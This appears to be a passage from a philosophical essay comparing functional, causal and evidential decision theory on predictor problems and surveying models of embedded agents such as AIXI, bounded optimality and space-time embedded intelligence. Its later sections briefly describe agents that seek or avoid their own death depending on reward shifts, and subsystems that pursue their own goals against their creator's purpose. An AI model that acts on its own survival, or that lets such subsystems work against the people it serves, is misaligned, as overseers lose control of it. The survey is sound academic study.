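If the predictor errs with probability ε and the agent values its life at L dollars, planning to take Left has an expected cost of εL, and planning to take Right has an expected cost of (1 − ε) × $100. If ε is 10⁻²⁴, Left is the better plan when L is below about $10²⁶. An agent that valued its life at a trillion dollars would lose an average of a trillionth of a dollar by planning to take Left. Among a trillion trillion agents, about one would die if they all planned to take Left, whereas they would pay a total of about $10²⁶ if they all planned to take Right.

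An agent that already sees the bomb loses L by taking Left and $100 by taking Right. FDT still recommends Left, while CDT and EDT recommend Right.

As the predictor improves, the expected loss from planning to take Left shrinks smoothly to zero, so it makes little difference to the planner whether an error is impossible or extremely rare. But an agent that sees the bomb and takes Left loses all of L, however small ε is. This problem vanishes only at ε = 0, because then no agent that would take Left sees a bomb. So treating the predictor as perfect is a harmless simplification only for someone who judges plans rather than acts.

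### Judging plans and judging acts

MacAskill argues that FDT violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain which state it is in and what each act would bring should take the act with the highest utility. He anticipates the reply that nobody should be certain of such facts, and says that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs can do worse on average than one who doesn't. Suppose a predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. You win $2 if you call it correctly and owe $1 if you don't, but she pays out only if she predicts that you would pay if you lost. Once you have lost, you can walk away, and under Guaranteed Payoffs you should. But if she predicts that you would, she won't pay when you win, so the bet is worth nothing to you. If you were willing to pay, the bet would be worth 50 cents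 on average. The hitchhiker who pays the driver after reaching town also violates the principle.

MacAskill would use CDT to evaluate dispositions and acts separately. On his view, it may be best to be the kind of person who pays the driver, even though paying is a mistake. He thinks FDT's defenders confuse which acts are rational with which decision procedure is best to have. He thinks the best procedure would be a messy set of rules of thumb that depends on the agent's circumstances.

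*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) answers that an agent that would take Left almost never sees the bomb. It quotes a comparison that likens criticizing this agent to mocking people for boarding a plane that later crashed, when we should judge them by what they knew at the time. The comparison leaves out the hardest part of MacAskill's case, because the passengers don't know about the crash when they board, while the agent sees the bomb and can still take the other box.

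Demski gives a stronger reply to MacAskill in the comments on MacAskill's essay. He holds that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across all the cases that account allows. In Bomb, the predictor's error rate is part of the problem, so the cases she predicts correctly should count too. Updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT, applies this standard by picking the policy with the highest expected utility under the agent's original probabilities.

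MacAskill objects that such an agent would ignore what it learns. If it expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but found the opposite after tasting both, avocado would still be the better choice by its original probabilities. Demski replies that the agent can adopt a policy of choosing whichever it turns out to like, which has a higher expected utility by those same probabilities than always choosing avocado. Planning in advance usually gives the same result as learning and then choosing, except when something else, such as a predictor, responds to what the agent would do in situations it might never face.

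In a later essay, Demski adds that a problem is a fair test of an agent only if the agent's beliefs match what happens when we put it in that problem. He thinks the transparent boxes can meet this condition, because the predictor can consider what any agent would do on seeing both boxes full, even if the agent never sees them full. If we then compare average results, agents that choose policies in advance do best. He also suggests that an agent's many decisions should serve a shared purpose rather than work against each other. But he recognises that an agent that chooses policies needs starting probabilities, and that it is unclear what these should be. He also allows that an agent might care only about the world it is actually in, and could then reasonably choose act by act.

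The agent's choice therefore depends largely on what it cares about. Suppose the predictor simulated the agent looking at a bomb, so an agent that sees one can't tell whether it is itself real or simulated. A selfish agent may reason that its choice won't harm it if it is simulated but could kill it if it is real, so it should take Right.

An agent that cares as much about its real counterpart as about itself could consistently settle on either box. If it expects to take Left, it is almost certainly the simulation, because the real agent would then hardly ever see a bomb. Taking Left therefore saves the real agent $100. If it expects to take Right, it is about as likely to be real as simulated, so taking Left would be far too dangerous.

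### Do FDT agents do better?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives the example of a man who has done something that would ruin him if it became public. A blackmailer demands a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and no similar case will ever arise again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because the man is already being blackmailed. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

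He is also unconvinced that FDT agents do better. Among agents already facing blackmail, those who follow CDT lose $1 and those who follow FDT are ruined. FDT agents can do better only if we also count how often each kind faces blackmail. Even then, the result depends on their surroundings, since someone might set out to punish FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such cases unfair, because the agent is punished for how it decides rather than for what it does.

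In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist, even miserably, so FDT recommends having children. But he already exists, and choosing not to have children could not change that. In this example, people who follow FDT have much worse lives than people who follow CDT.

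Schwarz would build a CDT agent with different preferences. A proud man might prefer ruin to giving in, and under CDT he should then refuse the blackmailer. Such an agent could be as hard to blackmail as one that follows FDT. This seems a sensible design for ordinary threats, but it doesn't carry over to Bomb, where the agent would have to prefer burning to death over losing $100.

It is also unclear when two physical things compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, but different functions if it means the same. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that both contain the same inner calculation, however people read the display. Errors raise the same difficulty, because if a bit flip made an ordinary calculator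 reverse every sign, we could say that it was computing the old function incorrectly or a new one correctly. An FDT agent would need to know which description to use before it could tell whether a damaged predictor's forecast still depended on its choice.

MacAskill adds that most predictors wouldn't run the agent's function at all. If Scots tended to take one box and the English both, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where people came from. The 2021 defence accepts that FDT then recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill also objects that, if we gradually turned a simple physical cause into a predictor, FDT's recommendation would switch at some arbitrary point. This would be less troubling if the dependence came in degrees, because the options could then be almost equally good at that point. Yudkowsky and Soares say that errors weaken the dependence without removing it, but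 they have no general method for measuring it.

### A threat made by mistake

Threat-makers can malfunction too. Suppose a robot never gives in to threats, and everyone who deals with it knows this. Rational threat-makers therefore leave it alone. But a mental glitch makes one threat-maker forget the robot's policy. He demands $1 and sets a device that will destroy $1,000,000 of the robot's property if it refuses. If the robot refuses, it loses the property even though its policy has already failed to deter him.

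Whether refusing was a good policy depends on g, the chance that a threat-maker glitches in this way when he meets the robot. Suppose he would always threaten a robot that pays. Refusing then costs an average of g × $1,000,000 per meeting, and paying costs $1. If g is one in a billion, refusing costs an average of a tenth of a cent and is the better policy. If g is one in 100,000, refusing costs an average of $10, and the robot should pay even by the standard of planning in advance.

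A more careful policy would be to refuse deliberate threats and pay when the threat-maker has clearly malfunctioned. At a glitch rate of one in 100,000, this would cost the robot an average of a thousandth of a cent. But the policy works only if threat-makers can't fake a glitch or cause one in themselves on purpose. If they can, the robot must again choose between paying everyone and paying no one.

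### Whose error was it?

When an agent that would take Left sees a bomb there, the predictor may have made a mistake, the agent may be mistaken about what it sees, or its hand may be about to slip. What the agent should do depends on which of these is most likely.

If the predictor made a mistake, the bomb is real and the dispute over whether to evaluate plans or acts remains. But the agent should also doubt that the predictor's error rate is as low as 10⁻²⁴. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor is a fraud who puts a bomb in Left whatever she expects. Planning to take Left then has an expected cost of about L divided by a billion, so it is the better plan only if L is below about $100 billion. If the chance of fraud is one in a million, the limit is about $100 million. Many people would value their lives at more than that, and they should plan to take Right even if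 they agree with FDT that plans are what matter.

If the agent's eyes are at fault, Left is empty and safe. Suppose a fault makes the agent see a bomb in an empty box one time in a billion, and the predictor is as good as MacAskill says. An agent that knows it would take Left should then put the chance of a real bomb at only about 10⁻¹⁵, for the same reason that most of the gas alarms were false. Even CDT would recommend Left, as long as L is below about $10¹⁷. But an agent that knows it would take Right should think the bomb is almost certainly real, because the predictor would have foreseen its choice. If the agent that would take Left sees the bomb in three independent looks, the bomb is 99.9% likely to be real, and CDT recommends Right.

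The agent can also slip and take the wrong box. Suppose this happens one time in a billion, and the predictor foresees the agent's decisions but not its slips. If the agent plans to take Right, there will nearly always be a bomb in Left, and the agent will burn to death by accident about one time in a billion. If it plans to take Left, it will burn about one time in a trillion trillion. Left is therefore the better plan, however highly the agent values its life. But if the agent does see a bomb, CDT still recommends deciding on Right, because the agent will almost certainly take the box it decides on.

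If the predictor also foresees slips, an agent that has decided on Left should take the bomb as a sign that its hand is about to slip. A slip is about a million billion times more likely than a mistake by the predictor, so the agent will almost certainly take Right by accident, lose $100 and survive.

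## How can an ideal agent be modelled as part of the physical world?

An agent that sees a bomb it did not expect has to consider whether the predictor made an error, or whether the agent itself misperceived something or failed to act as it intended. It can do this only if its model of the world includes each of these possible errors. The usual models of an ideal agent allow for errors in perception and action, but not in the agent's reasoning.

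### Playing the world like a video game

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the usual kind of ideal agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game. They call such agents dualistic. Their embedded agent, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same materials as the rest of it.

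The best-known dualistic agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI sends out an action a and gets back an observation o and a numerical reward r. It begins by giving a weight W to every possible course of events up to some final step m:

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

Here q is a program that might be running the world, and U is an idealised computer that runs it. The sum includes every program that would respond to the actions a₁…aₘ with exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so a 10-bit program adds 1/1,024 to the weight and a 20-bit program adds about a millionth. Simple worlds therefore start out more probable than complicated ones.

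At step k, AIXI then chooses

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W

The bracket is the total reward from now until the end. Each Σ sums over the possible observations and rewards at one step, and each max picks the best action at one step, given what AIXI would have seen by then. The "arg max" returns the best current action, not its value. Programs that conflict with what AIXI has already seen drop out of W, which has the same effect as conditionalisation.

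AIXI is not factually omniscient, since it starts out not knowing which program runs its world. But it needs more than unlimited computing power, because no program could carry out its calculations exactly, however long it ran.

### Which errors fit into the model

Faulty sensors and motors are easy to include in the model. AIXI's observations are only the signals that reach it, so a program q can describe a gas tank, a sensor and the sensor's false alarms. AIXI's actions are like the labelled commands of Schwarz's robot, so q can also include whatever happens between the command and the movement. The faults can also be random. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a second definition of AIXI's beliefs, equivalent up to a constant factor, that averages over worlds with chance events.

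The programs AIXI considers as possible environments have no place for a fault in AIXI's own calculation. They are all computable and the calculation isn't, so none of them contains it. The formula also makes no allowance for future errors in the calculation, since each later max is computed as if AIXI will pick the best action at that step.

Suppose a robot that follows the formula can take a shortcut past a strong source of radiation. The shortcut gains 1 unit of reward, and the robot's later tasks are worth 100 if it chooses well. The radiation leaves its camera and wheels unharmed but scrambles its reasoning so badly that it will earn nothing from those tasks. Under the formula, the shortcut is worth 101 and the long way round is worth 100, so the robot takes the shortcut, which is really worth only 1.

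### The anvil problem

The same gap could lead an agent to destroy itself. *Anvil Problem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". He thinks AIXI can't conceive of an outside event changing how its own calculation works. None of its hypotheses include the anvil crushing the processor it runs on.

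Some of AIXI's hypotheses, however, are programs that print a few observations and then run forever without printing another. AIXI can't exclude them all, so its probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, meaning that it will see and do nothing more.

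On this reading, death is worth the same as a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows the true chances and gets rewards between 0 and 1 will therefore try to avoid death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0, the agent will seek death instead. Subtracting a constant from every utility normally doesn't affect an agent's choices, but here the value of death stays at 0.

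Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI becomes steadily more confident of surviving, whatever the true risk. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 1% chance of death at each step. After surviving 1,000 steps, its credence in the dangerous world is only about 0.00004, and it puts the chance of dying at the next step at about four in ten million. If the world is in fact dangerous, only about one such agent in 23,000 will last that long, but every survivor will be this confident. AIXI may still expect to die if it does something it has never done, such as dropping the anvil.

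AIXI can suspect that an anvil would end its observations, but it can't infer this from what it knows about metal and silicon, as an engineer could. If the anvil only dented the processor, so that observations kept arriving but the reasoning went wrong, AIXI would have no hypothesis that described the damage.

Dualism need not be fatal in practice, since people who believe in immaterial souls still step out of the way of falling objects. *Anvil Problem* mentions an argument that a small change to AIXI may be enough. AIXI normally accepts every past action as its own, including any that a fault produced. The modified agent would instead recalculate what it *should* have done at each past step and compare this with what it saw its body do. After a few harmless doses of radiation, the robot could then notice that its movements stop matching its choices near the source. It would treat this like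 a faulty motor and expect a large dose to make it lose control permanently. But the repair works only if someone arranges the harmless doses first and the recalculation is free of error.

### Predicting one's own actions

A more direct remedy is to include the agent's own actions in its model. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called joint AIXI, which treats actions and observations as one long sequence and looks for programs that could have produced all of it. The model can then include a single hidden cause that affects both what the agent does and what it sees.

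The vault robot described earlier needs a hypothesis of this kind, because damp air both short-circuits its wiring and makes opening the vault harmful. But when joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to programs that predicted that action, which Wyeth and Hutter identify as a kind of evidential decision theory. It could therefore repeat the mistake of leaving the vault shut because opening it would be a sign of damp.

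Self-AIXI, an earlier proposal, is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment, but treats the two as independent. It therefore makes essentially the same predictions about the vault as ordinary AIXI, so it would open the vault. The drawback is that if a short circuit makes the robot open the vault by accident, it won't take this as evidence of damp, although it should.

Joint AIXI can also fail to learn a very simple pattern. Suppose each action is a 0 or a 1, and the reward always copies the action, so the sequence of actions and rewards might run 00 11 11 00. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some endless sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the rewards so far shrinks to zero, while ordinary AIXI's probability never falls below some fixed positive number.

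The problem again arises because the probabilities add up to less than 1. If joint AIXI rescales them to add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, though the question is open. The answer matters for an agent that malfunctions at random. Their negative result is also limited, because it assumes that an adversary picks the sequence of actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself.

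*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes a more basic criticism. Joint AIXI considers only sequences that a program could approximate in a certain way, and its own behaviour probably isn't one of them. If so, joint AIXI's attempt to include itself in its model fails, for much the same reason that AIXI can't do so. The paper adds that Wyeth and Hutter offered joint AIXI to illustrate what goes wrong, not as a solution.

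Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which uses an imaginary oracle like the one in Taylor's construction. The oracle is also available within the worlds that reflective AIXI considers, so those worlds can contain agents as powerful as itself. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so a theory of such an agent can't explain how much effort a machine should put into avoiding its own mistakes.

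### Choosing when the world contains the chooser

Other researchers take the agent's model of the world as given and ask how the agent should choose. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe an agent that acts many times in a world with a hidden state, which can influence both what the agent observes and what it does. The world may even alter the agent's algorithm, so that the agent takes actions it did not plan.

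The model must give every action a positive probability. This avoids dividing by zero but exposes an evidential agent to the cosmic-ray problem.

When an agent acts more than once, EDT splits into two theories:

| Theory | What the agent uses as evidence about the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | Its history and its next action |
| Policy-evidential | Its history and its whole plan for the future |
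| Causal | Its history only |

CDT does not split, because an action that the agent is only planning gives it no evidence in any case.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people ill and makes them want to stroke cats. A man who may have the parasite can pay a doctor to test him and remove it. If he doesn't, he may later meet a kitten. Stroking the kitten is pleasant and harmless, but it is a sign of infection, so neither kind of evidential agent would stroke it.

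The policy-evidential agent reasons at once that he is someone who *wouldn't* stroke a kitten, concludes that he is less likely to be infected, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws no such conclusion until he meets a kitten, so he sees the doctor. A robot could make the policy-evidential agent's mistake about its own hardware. If faulty robots tend to turn right at a certain fork, it might plan to turn left, take the plan as evidence that its hardware is sound, and cancel its inspection.

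Everitt and colleagues limit such wishful planning by requiring an agent to plan only what it would still choose when the time came. Without this requirement, a policy-evidential agent might make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rained. The requirement rules out most plans of this sort, because once it was raining the agent would usually prefer to do something else.

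This approach doesn't explain where the agent's model comes from. It also leaves out errors in deliberation. The world can interfere with what the agent does after deliberating, but the theories define the best policy by an exact calculation and don't consider that a machine might get that calculation wrong.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, instead start with the machine that runs the agent's program. Their example is a personal computer playing chess under tournament rules. In principle, a program could search every line of play to the end and find the best move each time, but it would lose every game on time. No program that the computer can run matches the perfectly rational player, which always makes the move with the highest expected score.

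They therefore propose a different ideal. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility that results when machine M runs program l in a set of environments E, each with its own probability. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

This ideal is always attainable. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Some of these play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results.

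It also differs from earlier ideals that allow for the time thinking takes. One could ask an agent to think in the best possible way before each move, but working out what that is would also take thinking, often more than choosing the move itself. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by optimising the agent's program, which the designer chooses once, rather than each individual choice.

One of their theorems covers tasks in which each second of delay lowers utility by a fixed amount c. The best program for such a task runs only the procedure with the highest value of q − ct, where t is the procedure's running time in seconds and q is the expected utility of its decision.

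Their definition treats the machine as reliable, but it is easy to extend to one that flips bits. Suppose a robot has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a mushroom is safe. A right answer is worth 10 units, a wrong one −1,000 and no answer 0. The calculation takes one second, and each second of calculation reduces the payoff by 1 unit. A bit flip reverses the result in one run out of a hundred, independently of the other runs.

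| Program | Chance of a wrong answer | Average time | Value with bit flips | Value without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate once | 1% | 1 second | −1.1 | 9 |
| Repeat until one answer leads by two | 0.01% | 2.04 seconds | 7.86 | 8 |
| Majority vote of three runs | 0.03% | 3 seconds | 6.70 | 7 |
| Majority vote of five runs | 0.001% | 5 seconds | 4.99 | 5 |

Calculating once is best on a machine without errors, where any checking wastes time, but on the machine that flips bits it is worse than not answering at all. The best of these programs runs the calculation twice, answers if the results agree, and otherwise repeats it until one answer is two ahead, so it spends about half its time checking. The first two programs are equally good when a run goes wrong about one time in a thousand, so below that rate the robot shouldn't check.

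The vote of five makes about a tenth as many mistakes as the single run, but the extra reliability isn't worth three more seconds. The ideal program for this machine is therefore one that is known to give a wrong answer about once in 10,000 questions.

The table assumes that the comparison of results never fails. If it failed one time in 10,000, the best program would lose about 0.1 units and still do far better than the others. The robot would lose more, about 5 units per question, if half of the wrong results came from a defect that spoiled every run in the same way. The best program could then include a slower second method that used different circuits.

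Bounded optimality lacks some of what people expect of an ideal. It is relative to the machine, so the best program for a very limited computer counts as optimal even if it usually does badly. The standard is also a program's average result, so a bounded-optimal agent may make a choice that is clearly bad by its own standards, because a program that avoided that mistake would do worse in other cases.

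### Letting the world run the program

The machine M in Russell and Subramanian's definition is still separate from the environment. We can give it a fixed error rate, but the robot's actions can't change that rate, even if it walks into a hot room or drops an anvil on itself. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this last separation in two steps.

An ideal agent can be modelled as part of the physical world in two steps. The first puts the agent's code and memory inside the environment. At each step in time, the agent proposes what its code should be next, and the environment determines what it will be. Usually the two match, but a particle, an engineer or an anvil can make them differ. At this stage, a separate, unlimited computer still runs the code. The second step removes that computer, so the environment does all the agent's computing by its own laws.

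What is left of the agent is a string of bits, π₁, that someone places in the world at the start. Its value comes from a short formula:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum is over everything the agent's part of the world might turn into next. ρ is the probability of each possibility under the world's laws, or our best estimate of them. u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ sets how much step t counts. The best agent is the π₁ with the highest value among all strings up to some maximum length. The formula no longer contains actions or observations, and all errors are now of one kind. A misread sensor, a jerking arm and a corrupted calculation are all possible changes to the bits, with probabilities given by ρ.

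Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and its utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can drift into the square and destroy the heart.

Suppose gliders have a 1% chance of destroying an unprotected heart at each step, so that it lasts about 100 steps on average. A design that builds a shield around itself might have a 10% chance of failing during construction, but afterwards a chance of one in 10,000 of losing its heart at each step. It would last about 9,000 steps on average, so it is the better agent. The design need not represent its heart, its utility or the danger.

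The formula covers every physical error, but it gives up most of what distinguishes an agent from the rest of the world. Once the program runs, the boundary between it and its surroundings may blur or vanish. Orseau and Ring say that the only genuine choice belongs to whoever writes the first program. They also admit that we know very little about ρ, the term for the universe. No agent can do well in every possible world, because for any agent there is a world that always gives it nothing and gives every other agent full reward. Wyeth and Hutter object that the framework makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. Their objection seems fair if one wants advice on how to choose, but the formula still clearly defines what a designer should try to achieve.

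*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also places the agent's computing inside the environment. The environment can simulate any algorithm, and an embedded agent is an algorithm it is simulating. The paper characterises what an agent can do by the complexity of its behaviour, roughly the length of the shortest program that would produce the same inputs and outputs. Physical error is hard to define in this model, because if a bit flips in the simulation, we could say either that the environment is running the old agent badly or that it is now running a different agent. The same ambiguity arose for the calculator that reversed its signs.

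### The view from inside

In Orseau and Ring's account, someone outside the world compares the possible programs. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory for Emmy, who has to choose from inside the world, but they say nobody has one yet. Unlike Alexei, Emmy has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else.

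Each difference undermines something AIXI relies on. AIXI picks the best action by comparing how the world would respond to each. But Emmy's action is itself a fact about the world, and if she knows herself well enough, she may be able to prove what it will be. In a version of the five-and-ten problem, an agent looks for proofs about what it would get by taking each bill, and takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so would get it more. By Löb's theorem, which also kept the agent from crossing the troll's bridge, it can prove that taking the $10 would get it nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof contains no error, because a statement about what follows from taking the $10 is trivially true if the agent never takes it.

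Emmy's size is a problem for learning. A robot with a gigabyte of memory can't store an exact description of a room that contains that gigabyte and anything else. Emmy therefore can't consider the true state of the world in full detail, but the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers.

She also has to trust her future selves. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announces work by Fallenstein and Soares on space-time embedded agents, describes how this can go wrong even without a hardware fault. In one model based on formal logic, an agent that reasons naively about its future selves can put off an important task forever, because each day it can leave the task to the next day's version.

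Finally, Emmy's parts can work against her. Demski and Garrabrant are concerned mainly with parts that pursue their own goals, rather than with errors caused by stray particles. For example, a subsystem she sets up to make money for some larger purpose may do so in ways that defeat that purpose. Rerunning a calculation protects her against random flips, but not against a part that works as designed and gives the same bad advice every time.

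Bounded optimality and space-time embedding avoid most of these problems by leaving the choice of program to a designer. But Orseau and Ring point out that the programmers are also part of the environment. So, like Emmy, whoever works out which program is best has a brain smaller than the world and may make mistakes in the calculation.
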